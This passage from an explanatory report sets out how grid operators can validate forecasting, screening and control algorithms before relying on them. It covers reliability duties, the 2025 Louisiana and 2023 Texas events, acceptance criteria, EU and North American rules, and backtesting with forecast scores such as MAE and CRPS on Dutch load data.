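# Validating Algorithms for Power Grid Operations Before They Are Trusted

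## What grid operators do and where algorithms help them

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through lines and transformers. A grid operator is the organisation that runs a grid minute by minute, from a control room staffed around the clock. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Operators have relied on software for decades, and some of the newer tools use machine learning, which derives its rules from data. Validating such a tool means gathering evidence, before anyone depends on it, that it does a stated job well enough.

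### Balance, limits and the next failure

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), from the US federal energy regulator, lists two duties among the fundamentals of reliability: balancing supply and demand in real time, and keeping equipment within its limits. Balancing must be continuous because the wires store almost no energy. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe) falls. Automatic controls respond within seconds. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025) describes them as autonomous devices that act when a measured quantity crosses a trigger value. Operators act more slowly, calling on reserves, adjusting generators' schedules and deciding which plants must be running by evening.

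Limits are harder to picture. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and protective equipment may then disconnect it. Voltage that falls too far can collapse across a whole area. Nor can an operator simply send power down a chosen line, because power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. In the simplest approximation, the flow on a line is

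f = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends and x is its reactance, roughly its opposition to alternating current. Two lines between the same two points share one angle difference, so the line with half the reactance carries twice the power. If one of them fails, its share moves to the other at once.

Operators plan for possible failures as well as current conditions. A contingency is the sudden loss of one or more grid elements, such as a line, transformer or generator. A grid has N-1 security if it stays within its limits after the loss of any single element.

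Grid operators use an energy management system to check whether the grid would stay within its limits if it lost any one element. The system receives measurements of voltage, power and breaker positions every few seconds. Some readings are missing or plainly wrong, and the rest contradict one another slightly. State estimation finds the voltages and angles that best fit the readings, usually by minimising the squared gaps between measured and calculated values, with more weight on the more accurate meters. A power flow calculation works out voltages and line loadings across the grid from its generation, demand and layout. A contingency study removes one element from the model, repeats the power flow calculation and compares every line and voltage with its limit, then restores the element and moves on to the next. On a large grid this can take thousands of calculations, and operators need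 new results every few minutes.

### One evening peak

A hypothetical city imports power from the south over two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). The morning forecast puts peak evening demand at 2,000 MW. Power stations inside the city will supply 1,100 MW, which leaves 900 MW to import, or 450 MW on each line. If one line fails, the other can carry all 900 MW. The schedule therefore has N-1 security, and the operator approves it.

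The afternoon is hotter than the forecast assumed. By six o'clock demand has reached 2,200 MW, and the southern generators are supplying the extra 200 MW. Each line now carries 550 MW, little more than half its capacity, so neither sets off an alarm. But the contingency study shows that if either line were lost, the other would have to carry 1,100 MW, 10% more than its capacity.

Suppose there is also a third line, weaker and normally disconnected, with a limit of 250 MW. Connecting it would draw 200 MW onto it and reduce the load on the two main lines to 450 MW each. If one main line then failed, the 1,100 MW would divide between the other main line and the weak line in the ratio 450 to 200, which puts about 338 MW on the weak line. The weak line would trip, leaving the main line with the whole 1,100 MW, the same load it would have carried if the third line had never been connected.

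Starting a 150 MW gas turbine inside the city works because it reduces imports to 950 MW, which one line can carry alone. If the turbine fails, both lines can still share the load. If no turbine is available in time, the operator may have to disconnect 100 MW of customers while all the lines are still working.

Something similar happened in Louisiana on 25 May 2025, though the cause was equipment out of service. The local utility's review, Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), found that forecast errors played no part. A tornado had taken out one of four major lines into the area, and a dozen generating units were down. At 4 p.m. the regional operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), completed a study showing that if a particular 500-kilovolt line failed, a 230-kilovolt line would overload and failures might spread. Reliability standards allow 30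 minutes to correct such a condition. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025) records that two utilities were ordered to cut a total of 600 MW while the 500-kilovolt line was still in service. About 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

Entergy had expected to avoid this by switching the network to a new layout, which it had proposed three days earlier. Shortly before 1 p.m. on the day itself, MISO said that the change "relieves the constraint entirely", but at 4:25 p.m. it told Entergy that the change would not work. Entergy's models still showed that it would, but they covered less of the grid than MISO's. Entergy later understood that MISO's models had shown a voltage problem. At 6:18 p.m., with customers disconnected and the strain lower, operators made the switch after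 all to help restore supply.

The two duties can also conflict. On 6 September 2023, with Dallas at 105°F, ERCOT was using reserves to serve demand by 2:57 p.m. (ERCOT, 2023). Solar output then fell as the sun set. South Texas had spare wind power, but according to American Public Power Association coverage of ERCOT's report, its flow north pushed a major 345-kilovolt line past its post-contingency limit, the loading at which another failure would overload it. To protect the line, ERCOT cut generation in the south while the state was short of supply. The cut was about 1,000 MW, according to a former ERCOT chief quoted in Energy Connects' *Texas Power Emergency Hinged on Stranded Wind-Farm Supplies*. Frequency fell, and ERCOT declared an emergency at around 7:30 p.m. It lasted a little over an hour, Utility Dive reported, and the state narrowly avoided blackouts.

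### Five jobs for algorithms

Algorithms can help at each point in such an evening. They are best sorted by what has to happen before a mistake reaches the grid.

| Job | Output | How an error reaches the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Demand, wind, sun or battery charge in the hours and days ahead | Through the schedule: too few plants are running at the peak |
| Screening | A shortlist of contingencies that deserve full study | A dangerous case is missing from the list, so nobody acts on it |
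| Recommending | Proposed switching or changes in generation | An operator accepts bad advice |
| Controlling | A command to a breaker, generator, battery or building | Directly, perhaps before anyone can step in |
| Drafting text | Summaries, logs, answers about procedures | Someone relies on a false statement |

Grid operators already use machine learning, mainly for forecasting. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, note that researchers had tried neural networks on demand forecasts by 1990. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, now uses machine learning to forecast the charge held in the state's batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers. It averages seven models, updates the result every hour and forecasts from two hours to a week ahead. It uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

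Learned screening is appealing because it is fast. Uncertainty about demand, generation and weather can produce billions of plausible scenarios, but operators evaluate only a handful, according to Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. ERCOT has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because searching for operating plans that survive contingencies takes so much computation that it has to limit what it studies in real time. A surrogate model, a fast approximation of the slow physical calculation, could widen the search. Hamann speaks of speedups of up to a thousandfold for studies of new connections. But the table understates the risk of screening, because operators can question a strange recommendation but never see a contingency that the screen has wrongly discarded.

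Most control that acts within seconds still follows fixed triggers, and ERCOT lists learned control of frequency and voltage only as a possible use for the industry. Learned control has already begun outside the control room. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings. In a model of one very cold European week, the software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent.

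Drafting text is the safest of the five jobs, as long as the software only writes. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a system that connects language models to a grid simulator so that they can run studies for transmission operators, under human oversight. This moves the models from drafting towards recommending. A tool's level of autonomy, meaning how far it may go without a person's approval, is a separate choice from the job it does.

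### Four properties and three ambiguous words

Validation concerns four properties. Accuracy is how close a tool's output is to the right answer. For a forecast, the right answer is what later happened, and for a surrogate model it is usually the result of the full calculation. Fidelity is how closely a simulator, data set or learned model reproduces the real grid's behaviour. Stability concerns what happens after a change in the grid or in the tool's inputs. Cyber security is the protection of a tool, its data and its connections against deliberate interference.

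Power engineers and software engineers use some of the same words for different things, especially "security." A grid engineer calls a plan secure if it has N-1 security, meaning that the next failure would do no harm, while a software engineer calls a tool secure if an intruder cannot corrupt it. These properties are independent, so a tool that is well protected against intruders can still recommend switching that leaves a city one failure away from an overload.

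"Stability" also has two meanings. Dynamic stability means that the grid, with its controllers acting on it, tends to settle after a disturbance instead of oscillating or collapsing. Output stability means that an algorithm tends to give the same or a similar answer when its inputs change slightly. A controller that responds smoothly to every input can still make the grid oscillate if its commands arrive half a second late. An advisory tool may alternate between two equally good switching plans whenever a meter reading changes slightly. The grid would settle under either plan, but the operator will soon stop trusting the tool.

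"Fidelity" can refer to different comparisons. A simulator has fidelity if it behaves like the real grid. But developers often train a learned model on a simulator's output and then report how well it matches that simulator rather than the grid. The errors can add up. If the learned model's line flows are within 1 per cent of the simulator's, and the simulator's are within 5 per cent of the real ones, the learned model's may be off by about 6 per cent. In Louisiana, a surrogate model that perfectly copied Entergy's narrower studies would have shown the switching plan as acceptable at 4:25 p.m.

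### Why a learned model needs its own kind of test

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters. To train a demand forecaster, the developer collects records from past days, each listing the temperatures, hour, day of the week and actual demand. A training program predicts the demand for each record, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Chen and colleagues note that the resulting model is based on sampled data, whereas older methods use scientific equations, and that a large model may have millions or even billions of parameters.

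A very flexible model can fit the quirks of its training examples and do badly on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. Developers therefore keep some days out of training and test the model on them. A good score on those days is evidence that the model has learned a pattern that will recur, but only for days like the ones in the test.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a tool was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The Texas emergency shows how easily this can happen. Demand that day reached 82,705 MW, a September record, compared with a peak of 72,370 MW the previous September. Data from earlier Augusts might have included extreme heat, but solar output falls earlier in the evening in September (ERCOT, 2023). A model could have been trained on many examples of very high demand and of early sunsets, but hardly any of both together. RAND warns that algorithms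 could make erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies that are poorly represented in their training data. Operators also have the least room for mistakes during these events.

Grid conditions can also change when other operators adopt AI. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid in which a growing number of operators had AI. Overall performance began to decline because the operators without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected actions. A tool that passed its tests when neighbouring operators used conventional methods may therefore face different conditions once they adopt AI.

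A fixed formula can still be wrong. Entergy's models used established physics and gave the wrong answer because they left out part of the grid. But a formula has a written specification that covers every input. An engineer can read the power flow equations, compare the code with them line by line, and work a small case by hand, as with the two lines above. The specification for a learned forecaster might read "within 2 per cent of actual demand on 95 days in 100". That states the accuracy the buyer wants but gives no rule for turning Tuesday's weather into Tuesday's demand, and an engineer can't find one by reading a million parameters. For some models, mathematicians can prove bounds on the error within a defined range of inputs. Otherwise, engineers have to gather evidence by running the model on well-chosen cases and recording the results.

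In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why. Models can also change after they are tested. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously as the Texas grid evolves, and each round can alter the parameters that produced the earlier test results.

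## Stating what the tool must do and how good is good enough

Engineers cannot judge a demand forecasting tool until they know what the grid operator will do with its forecasts. A tool that is "98 per cent accurate" could be useful or dangerous, depending on who acts on its forecasts and how quickly. The developer and the operator therefore start by writing a statement of use, which names the decision the tool supports, its inputs, its tested range (the conditions for which there is evidence that it works), its degree of autonomy, the fallback and the consequence of an error. Here is an example for an imaginary tool that sets reserves, the spare generation an operator keeps ready, on a grid with 50,000 MW of demand.

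| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | How much reserve to hold in each hour of tomorrow |
| Inputs | Metered demand up to 8 a.m., the 9 a.m. weather forecast, the calendar |
| Tested range | Demand of 25,000 to 55,000 MW, temperatures of −5 to 38°C, no hurricane warning |
| Autonomy | Sets the reserve without anyone's approval |
| Fallback | A fixed reserve of 4,200 MW if an input is missing or out of range |
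| Consequence of error | Too little reserve: customers may lose power when a generator fails. Too much: wasted fuel and money |

The tested range needs the most care, because a list of separate limits can hide untested combinations, such as very high demand and an early sunset in Texas. The entry should also name the combinations that matter, such as demand above 48,000 MW after sunset, and say how many hours of each are in the test data.

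Software can compare each day's inputs with the range and switch to the fallback when they lie outside it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, recommends flagging inputs that lie outside the training data. It also recommends returning control to people or to conservative fixed rules when a model's output is outside expected bounds or its confidence is low. Checking inputs is safer than checking outputs and confidence, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The fallback must also work in practice, so staff need to keep practising any manual method it depends on.

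### Who acts on the output

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its November 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations distinguishes three ways to use the software. In active control, the software sends commands itself. In co-pilot mode, it proposes an action and an operator approves or rejects it. In decision support, it supplies information, such as a forecast or a ranked list of contingencies, and the operator decides what to do.

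The safety of co-pilot mode depends on how many bad proposals the operator catches. Suppose a tool proposes 40 switching actions a day and one in 100 would do harm. That makes one harmful proposal every two and a half days. If operators catch nine in ten of them, one gets through about every 25 days. If they catch only one in ten, one gets through about every three days, and the grid is almost as exposed as under active control, even though an operator still approves each action.

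Several things lower the catch rate. Checking a proposal properly may require a contingency study that takes a few minutes, and in an emergency five proposals can arrive in that time. When 99 proposals in 100 are sound, approving them becomes a habit. This feeds automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The operator's experience also affects the catch rate. In an April 2024 filing to the US Department of Energy, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC welcomed the prospect that AI tools would let less experienced operators do a senior operator's tasks. But those operators would also be the ones approving the tools' proposals. Stewart and colleagues add that people may lose the skill to recognise risky decisions once software has taken over the work.

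The statement of use should therefore specify how long the operator has to decide, what independent information the screen shows and what happens if nobody responds. A tool that sends a command unless someone objects within 60 seconds is in active control, however it is marketed. The white paper covers the operator's side under human factors. When setting requirements, a developer should rely on the approval step to catch only the share of errors that operators have caught in trials.

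### Setting the pass mark

An acceptance criterion is a measurable threshold, fixed before testing, that a tool must meet for a stated purpose. A developer who sets the threshold after testing, with ten measures of error and five years of data to choose from, can nearly always find a test that the tool passes.

The natural baseline is the present method, run on the same hours with the same information. A new forecaster might cut the average error from 1,100 MW to 1,000 MW and still do worse on the 20 hottest evenings, when the operator most needs an accurate forecast. Those evenings should have a separate criterion, although 20 may be too few to show which method is better. If the present method is poor, a tool that beats it may still not be good enough to use.

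Physical limits don't depend on what the tool replaces. A switching plan fails if it would load a line to 104 per cent of its limit after a contingency, even if the operator's old plan would have loaded it to 110 per cent. If the tool only approximates the physics, the criterion has to allow for its error. If a line's limit is 1,000 MW and a surrogate model's flows may be off by 30 MW, any predicted flow above 970 MW could be an overload, and the operator should send that case for a full power flow calculation. A less accurate surrogate needs a wider margin, so it sends more cases for full study and saves less time. Time can also be a hard limit, and greater accuracy can't make up for missing it. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a tool that must adjust a battery within one second but receives its data through a path that takes five.

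Criteria should also reflect the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a screening tool raises a false alarm, the operator runs one unnecessary calculation, but if it discards a dangerous contingency, nobody acts on the danger. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. If one contingency in 100 is dangerous, a screen that labels every case safe is right 99 per cent of the time. A buyer might instead require no missed overloads in 10,000 cases with known answers, and accept false alarms in up to a fifth of the harmless ones.

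### A 2 per cent error on a 50,000 MW grid

Suppose the grid's largest generator produces 1,200 MW and a forecaster's average error is two per cent of 50,000 MW. That error is 1,000 MW, the output of a large power station.

First the operator displays the new forecast to staff beside actual demand and a second forecast. Staff hold a fixed reserve of 4,200 MW, of which 1,200 MW would replace the largest generator if it failed and 3,000 MW covers forecast errors. Because the reserve is fixed, an error of 1,000 MW doesn't change it. The new forecast passes if the old one was off by 1,100 MW on average and the new one is no worse on the hottest evenings.

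Now let the forecaster feed the tool in the table, which sets the reserve by itself. If the tool covers only the average error, it will hold 1,200 + 1,000 = 2,200 MW. But errors are often larger than their average. Assume that they follow a bell curve centred on zero. The average size of the error, M, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread of the errors, are then linked by

M = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

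so an average error of 1,000 MW means a standard deviation of about 1,250 MW. From that follows how often demand would exceed the forecast by more than the reserve set aside for it.

| Reserve for forecast error | Share of hours in which it is too small | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 21% | 1,860 |
| 2,000 MW | 5.5% | 480 |
| 3,000 MW | 0.8% | 73 |
| 3,900 MW | 0.1% | 8 |

With 1,000 MW set aside, the error would, in about one hour in five, use some of the reserve needed in case the largest generator fails. Operators could start more plants if they noticed in time, but the tool was meant to do that job for them.

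Suppose the acceptance criterion allows a shortfall in one hour in 1,000. To meet it with 1,000 MW set aside, the forecast errors would need a standard deviation of about 320 MW, which means an average error of about 260 MW, or 0.5 per cent of demand. The 2 per cent error that was good enough for the display is four times too large for the automatic tool.

Assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve probably makes the tool look better than it is. A missed heatwave makes the forecast wrong for many hours in a row, and very large errors tend to be more common than the curve implies. An operator would do better to count the large errors in the forecaster's own record.

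### Starting from the worst credible outcome

In consequence-driven analysis, the team identifies the worst credible outcome of a failure and bases the amount of evidence it must gather on that outcome. Engineers often measure risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. But the probability that a new learned model will fail is unknown before testing, and an optimistic guess would justify too little testing.

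Stewart and colleagues classify failures by whether the tool is unavailable, inaccurate or late. If the reserve-setting tool is unavailable or late, the fixed reserve of 4,200 MW applies and the harm is mostly financial. If it sets the reserve too low on a hot evening and the largest generator then fails, the operator may have to disconnect customers. Both events are ordinary enough that they could plausibly happen together. The team would then rate the outcome using Stewart and colleagues' criteria, which include the size and duration of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, cost and the staff's ability to reason about the system.

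The researchers rank uses by their own judgement of how serious the consequences of manipulated data or a tampered model could be. Predictive maintenance ranks lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. The researchers warn that the same use can rank higher or lower depending on how a utility has integrated the tool, so a buyer cannot rely on the ranking alone.

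The study also rates the consequences of not using a tool, on the same criteria. It rates them as high for AI in fault detection, because outages may grow and dangerous conditions may last longer, but only moderate for autonomous grid control. On these ratings, fault detection is the better early project because a utility could gain more from it at less risk.

A team facing a severe outcome can gather more evidence or make the outcome less severe. The operator might give the reserve-setting tool a fixed rule that reserves never fall below 4,200 MW on days above 35°C. A second rule could hand the decision to a person whenever an independent forecast differs by more than 1,500 MW. The tool could still save money on mild days, but it could no longer cut reserves below that level on the days when a mistake would do the most harm. Such rules take a few lines of code, which an engineer can check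 completely. For the display, a backtest on past data might be enough evidence. The automatic tool would also need a summer of shadow operation, in which it runs on live data while its output affects nothing.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the statement of use now has legal weight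 as well.

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* in May 2026, before the amendment. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a grid tool is high-risk under this heading only if it is a safety component, serves the management and operation of the supply, and belongs to a company its government has designated a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one network company and unregulated at its neighbour.

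The European Commission's draft gives examples for electricity that are hard to apply. It treats an anomaly detector that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but it also describes an anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks and treats that one as not high-risk. Demand forecasting is also not high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions. Neither is a tool that warns of impending outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. A missed warning might still let one happen, and the Commission addresses this only by assuming that other safeguards exist.

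The Commission accepts that a malfunction in forecasting grid imbalance could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link to harm. This fits poorly with the July amendment, under which any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the reserve-setting tool is a safety component. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

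For a high-risk tool, three articles of the Act bear directly on validation:

- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system before it enters service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. In other words, acceptance criteria become a legal duty.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.
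- Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as the poisoning of training data.

The 2026 amendment left the core requirements unchanged, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes. Under the amendment, a tool now counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the EU's separate law on the cyber security of digital products.

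It also postponed the duties for high-risk grid tools of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did so because technical standards and national authorities were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so they will hold even if the standards are late again.

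A tool already in service on the starting date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Operators who retrain their models every few months will want to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

### What North American rules cover

NERC enforces more than 100 mandatory standards on over 1,800 registered organisations, and the federal regulator FERC approves those standards in the United States. They apply to the operator's duties whatever software it uses, so the operator remains responsible for the result even if a learned screen does part of the work. BAL-002 requires an operator responsible for balancing to plan for enough reserve to replace its most severe single loss. TOP-001 and IRO-008 require an assessment of the grid's actual condition at least every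 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires transmission operators to have criteria for the quality of the data and analysis behind that assessment.

The cyber security standards, known as CIP, centre on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. They would normally cover a tool that sends commands to breakers, but may not cover a day-ahead forecaster, because its errors take hours to reach the grid. For the most critical control systems, CIP-010 requires a test before a software change goes live. That test is meant to confirm that the security controls still work, so a retrained model could pass it and forecast badly.

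BAL-002 would stop the hypothetical tool from planning for less than 1,200 MW of reserve, but the standard sets no accuracy requirement for the forecast that determines any reserve above that amount.

In its April 2024 filing, NERC broadly favoured AI and promised to monitor the risks. It listed possible uses including voltage control, stability control and protection settings that adapt without human adjustment. The November 2024 white paper offers guidance but creates no duties. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues still found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and no standardised way to test whether an AI tool is safe to deploy on the grid. They judged that existing standards do not fully address risks specific to AI.

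FERC could also regulate algorithms through its power over prices. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*, Slate, Parisot and colleagues (2024) explain that FERC must ensure that practices directly affecting wholesale rates are just and reasonable, and they think it could treat a utility's use of AI as such a practice. They cite Order No. 881 of 2021, which required transmission companies to adjust their line limits for air temperature, a calculation that AI could perform in real time. On this view, FERC could examine a reserve-setting tool that inflated prices, while the reliability standards would cover one that saved money but left the grid short of reserves.

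Neither the European nor the North American rules set a required accuracy for grid tools. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level and lets the provider choose the metric. It also requires that operators be able to override a tool, but sets no minimum for how many bad recommendations they must catch. NERC's standards specify how often an operator must assess the grid, but let the operator write its own criteria for the quality of the analysis. In Louisiana, MISO and Entergy could each have run every required assessment on time, with documented data and protected software, and still have disagreed about whether the switching plan would work.

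## Measuring accuracy on past data

In a backtest, engineers run a tool on past data, using only the information available at the time, and compare its output with what happened. Demand forecasting suits this method because each day brings a new forecast and, soon afterwards, the actual demand. It was also one of the first uses of machine learning at PJM, according to PJM's *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency*. PJM runs the grid for more than 65 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. Backtests require few resources, but they are easy to run badly, and most mistakes make the tool look better than it is.

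### Replaying the past without looking ahead

Developers should split the data by date. If they assign hours to the training and test sets at random, the model may train on demand at 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. on some day and then be tested on 4 p.m. that day. It can score well by guessing a value in between, but in live use it won't have the 5 p.m. figure when it forecasts 4 p.m. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, trained a model on Texas demand from 2018 to 2022, used 2023 to choose its settings and tested it on 2024 and 2025. The separate year for choosing settings matters because a developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that does best on the test years has, in effect, trained on those years.

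A walk-forward backtest imitates how operators periodically retrain their models. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, started with 180 days of Californian data, made one forecast a day and refitted their models every 90 days on all the data up to that date. This gave them 477 forecasts to score, each covering 48 hours.

Keeping later information out of a backtest's inputs is difficult because late meter readings, revised weather forecasts and market data arrive on different schedules. OpenSTEF's *BEAM* describes the backtesting module of OpenSTEF, an open-source forecasting package. The module stores each value with the time it first became available and hides from the model anything published after the simulated present. If a company corrects its 5 a.m. meter reading at noon, a forecast made at 6 a.m. must use the uncorrected one.

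A backtest that uses measured temperatures tests only how well the model predicts demand from weather. In live use, errors in the weather forecast also affect the demand forecast. Using measured temperatures is still the most tempting shortcut, because they are easier to find than archived weather forecasts.

Testers also need to set the hour at which the tool makes its forecast. PJM's day-ahead market closes at 11:00, and a later reliability run takes place at 18:00 (PJM, 2024). A forecast made at 18:00 has seven more hours of weather information than one made at 11:00, so a buyer shouldn't compare their scores.

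A simple baseline forecast copies demand from the same hour a week earlier. A model that can't beat this has learned very little. The operator's existing forecast is a harder baseline, and it may include human judgement. PJM (2020) noted that its operators used their experience to adjust its model's forecasts for the current and next day, so a new model would have to beat the old model and the operators together.

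Published scores are rarely comparable. Abubakkar and colleagues report an average error of 1.18 per cent of demand, but their model predicts only one hour ahead and uses measured weather. Hong and Lee's best model was off by 3.68 per cent when predicting 24 hours ahead. They compare this with 4.55 per cent for California's grid operator and call the comparison contextual. Their figure covers all the seasons in their backtest, while the operator's comes from nine days of a heatwave in July 2024, so the two numbers can't show which forecaster is better.

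### Three ways to score a forecast

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

where yᵢ is the actual load in period i, ŷᵢ is the forecast and n is the number of periods. Operators use it as a target. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview January 2026* (2026) shows a goal of 4,000 MW for the day-ahead forecast of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Dividing each miss by the actual load gives a percentage error, which allows comparison between large and small grids.

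Many tools also forecast a range. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, so a 95 per cent interval should contain the actual load about 95 times in 100. Coverage alone is a weak test, because a forecaster could give a far too wide range on 95 days and a far too narrow one on the other five, and still achieve 95 per cent.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole forecast distribution:

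CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the load will be no higher than x, y is the actual load, and the bracketed term is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The score is in the same units as the load, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute error.

Suppose the load at some point on the grid turns out to be 90, 100 or 110 MW, equally often. One tool always forecasts exactly 100 MW. Another gives each of the three values a probability of one third. The median of both forecasts is 100 MW, so both have a mean absolute error of 6.7 MW. The first tool's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, is also 6.7 MW. The second scores 2.2 MW when the load is 100 MW and 5.6 MW when it is 90 or 110 MW, for an average of 4.4 MW. Only the second tool would warn an operator that the load might reach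 110 MW.

### A test framework and 55 Dutch load series

Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026), in *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics*, apply these scores to congestion forecasting, which predicts when the load at a point on the grid will exceed what the equipment can safely carry. They work at VSL (the Dutch national measurement institute), Delft University of Technology and the distribution company Alliander. The model they tested forecasts the load for every quarter-hour of the next day. It trains on three months of measured loads, weather forecasts, typical customer profiles and electricity prices.

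Kok and colleagues argue that one test can't show whether such a model is trustworthy, because its inputs keep changing and its owners retrain it. Their draft framework has ten elements.

| Element | Work for a congestion forecast |
|---|---|
| Input quality | Watch for sudden changes in the accuracy of meters and weather forecasts |
| Input distribution | Compare current inputs with the training data |
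| Training data | Correct for past interventions and changes in grid layout |
| Explainability | Check whether the model relies on physically irrelevant inputs |
| Metrics | Choose the output and score that fit the decision |
| Past performance | Backtest, and split the results by node, season and weather |
| Uncertainty | Trace how errors in each input affect the forecast |
| Worst case | Search for small input changes that cause large errors |
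| Simulated data | Test on artificial loads whose true distribution is known |
| Software process | Use version control, issue tracking and automated tests |

If a meter reads 3 per cent too high, a model trained on its readings learns to allow for the error, and repairing the meter then makes the forecasts worse. Operators may have many such faults to find. ERCOT describes much of the data it is accumulating as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access.

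For the backtest, Alliander supplied 55 series of load measurements from solar parks, wind parks, transformers, substations and medium-voltage feeders, the lines that carry power from substations into neighbourhoods. Kok and colleagues compared two models, XGBoost and GBLinear. XGBoost combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about the inputs, while GBLinear computes a weighted sum of the inputs. The two had similar mean absolute errors, but GBLinear had the better CRPS. Kok and colleagues present this result as provisional, and full test reports are due by May 2028.

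OpenSTEF's *Benchmark Results* gives figures for the same 55 series. To make large and small nodes comparable, OpenSTEF divides each score by the node's operating range, the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its load.

| Node type | MAE, XGBoost | MAE, GBLinear | CRPS, XGBoost | CRPS, GBLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-voltage feeders | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Substations | 7.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
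| Transformers | 9.5% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Solar parks | 6.7% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Wind parks | 11.1% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| All 55 series | 8.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% | 5.1% |

The two models have about the same mean absolute error, but GBLinear's CRPS is about a fifth lower, so its forecast ranges match the actual loads better. Congestion planners need the upper end of the range more than the middle.

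The breakdown by node type can also mislead. XGBoost has a CRPS of 5.2 per cent for both solar parks and feeders, but the solar figure includes nights, when output is zero and easy to forecast. OpenSTEF also publishes scores that give more weight to periods of high load. On these, XGBoost scores 5.6 per cent for feeders and 11.3 per cent for solar parks. GBLinear's lead over XGBoost also widens, most of all for wind and solar parks.

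Buyers can check such results themselves. OpenSTEF's *XGBoost & GBLinear Benchmark* supplies the code and data to rerun the comparison, which takes 30 to 60 minutes on a laptop. These figures come from one Dutch company's grid in one year, so a company elsewhere should use its own load data instead.

Testers should also split results by season, weather, day of the week and time of day. If extreme hours have their own criterion, it is safer to pick those hours using something known beforehand, such as a forecast temperature above 35°C. If testers instead pick the hours in which demand turned out to be very high, a model that always forecasts too much will look excellent. Kok and colleagues warn that testers who score only the predicted overloads may choose a model that is poor at predicting load in general.

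### Overloads missing from the record

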